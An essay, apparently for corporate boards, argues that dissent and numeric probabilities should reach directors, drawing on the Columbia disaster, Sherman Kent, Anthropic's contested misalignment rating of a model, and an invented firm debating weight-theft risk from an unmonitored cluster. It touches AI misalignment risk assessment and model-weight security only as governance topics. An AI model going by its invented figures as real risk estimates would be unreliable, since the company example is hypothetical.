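Doubts can disappear when someone shortens a document for senior readers. On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers estimated the damage with a computer model and presented the results to NASA managers on slides. The heading of one slide suggested that the model erred on the side of caution. Near the bottom, the engineers noted that the foam was far outside the range of the test data, with a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches compared with 3 in the tests. Managers decided that the wing was safe. On 1 February, hot gas got into the wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

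The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at risk, and it criticised NASA for using slides in place of technical papers. Its analysis drew on the work of Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting information, though Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* notes that not everyone accepts his account. The crucial number was on the slide, after all, but it was under a heading that suggested the opposite. Some Australian companies similarly put bad news in the appendices of board papers.

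Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wanted outside help to photograph the space shuttle Columbia's wing in orbit. When managers would not request it, he wrote an email calling their decision wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers. NASA has since set up a formal procedure for dissent, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had one for decades. These procedures make objecting part of an engineer's job and give senior people the objection in the engineer's own words.

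Anthropic's decision to raise the misalignment rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The public knows this only because Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review the draft, using internal messages and documents, and published the result. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but published without fully addressing them. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, and this review left out the arguments of the people who disagreed, so directors would learn more from a page written by each side.

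### A probability, reasons and a name

Numbers are easier than prose to compare over time. A manager can explain away a rise from 3% to 39%, but can't deny that the number changed. Verbal ratings are much less precise. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of their leaders, later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

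Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" have the same weakness. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher" than for earlier models, which left readers to guess how much higher. In June Anthropic corrected a system card in which it had rated the same risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text.

The August report was more specific about novel biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that each well-resourced group would try to make one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then use or accidentally release the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the totals Mowshowitz quotes.

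The highest figure is 400 times the lowest, so this is hardly a measurement. But a critic can see which step to dispute and calculate how changing it would affect the total, which a rating of "low" wouldn't allow. Mowshowitz thinks 5–20% is far too low, given the history of accidental releases. Raising the top of that range to 50% would increase the highest total from 2% to 5% per decade.

The invented company could combine the strengths of both in a short note. Suppose its reverse stress test found the unmonitored cluster, and two people disagree about whether to shut the cluster down during repairs.

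| | Tom Hale, head of security | Mina Osei, network engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone steals the weights through the cluster before the repair is finished | 0.1% | 3% |
| Main reason | An attacker would first have to get past two other safeguards | Both safeguards accept the same password |
| What would change the estimate | Proof that the password works on both | A test showing that it does not |

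Shutting the cluster down would cost $20 million and prevent the theft, which would cost $5 billion. By the rule in the previous section, the shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above 0.4%. If the directors give Osei's estimate a weight of w and Hale's a weight of 1 − w, their combined estimate is 0.1% + 2.9% × w, which is above 0.4% when w is a little over 10%. They should therefore shut the cluster down even if they think Hale is much more likely to be right. The note also describes a test that could settle the argument within a day. If the directors had received only an agreed rating of "low", they would not have learned about the disagreement or the test.

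Directors will rarely find out whether 0.1% or 3% was the better estimate, but they can ask the same people to forecast common events, such as whether a repair will be late or a filter will fail its next test. If someone gives 40 events a 5% chance each, about two should happen. If eight do, directors should be wary of that person's low estimates of rarer dangers, because eight or more would happen less than one time in 1,000 if the forecasts were accurate and the events independent. Good forecasts of late repairs would not prove that someone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, since the two require different knowledge.

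Naming dissenters may deter some people from objecting, as the dismissals at OpenAI suggest. The head of internal audit could instead keep the name private and give the board only the reasons and the person's area of expertise. If nobody objects to a major decision, the board can have someone write a counter-case, as reviewers did for DeepMind's safety case, so that it does not mistake staff silence for agreement.
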